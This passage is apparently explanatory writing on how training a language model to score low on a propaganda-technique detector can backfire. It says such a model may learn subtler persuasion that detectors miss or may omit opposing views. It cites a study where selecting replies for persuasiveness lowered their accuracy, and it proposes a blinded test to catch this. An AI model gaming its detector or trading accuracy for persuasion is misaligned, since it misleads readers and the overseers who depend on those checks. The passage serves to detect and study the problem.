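Training that rewards a low count would favour the first two changes but not the third. It could even discourage the fourth, because detectors often flag strong words that a text only quotes. The model might then learn to leave out opponents altogether. It might also learn to express the same persuasion in subtler ways that detectors often miss.

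Optimising for a score can change something the score does not measure, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. For each turn of a conversation, they generated at least 12 replies and used a second model to select the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With Llama models, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of accurate claims, which the selection did not take into account, fell by 2.2 percentage points.

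A developer could test for the same problem in a model trained to avoid propaganda techniques. Before seeing any articles, someone would list the main facts and arguments on each side of every test thesis. Readers would then record which of these appeared in articles from the original and retrained models, without knowing which model wrote each article. Fact-checkers could rate the claims, and a detector not used in the training could count the techniques. If the technique count fell but the articles still presented only one side, the training would have changed their tone without making them more balanced.
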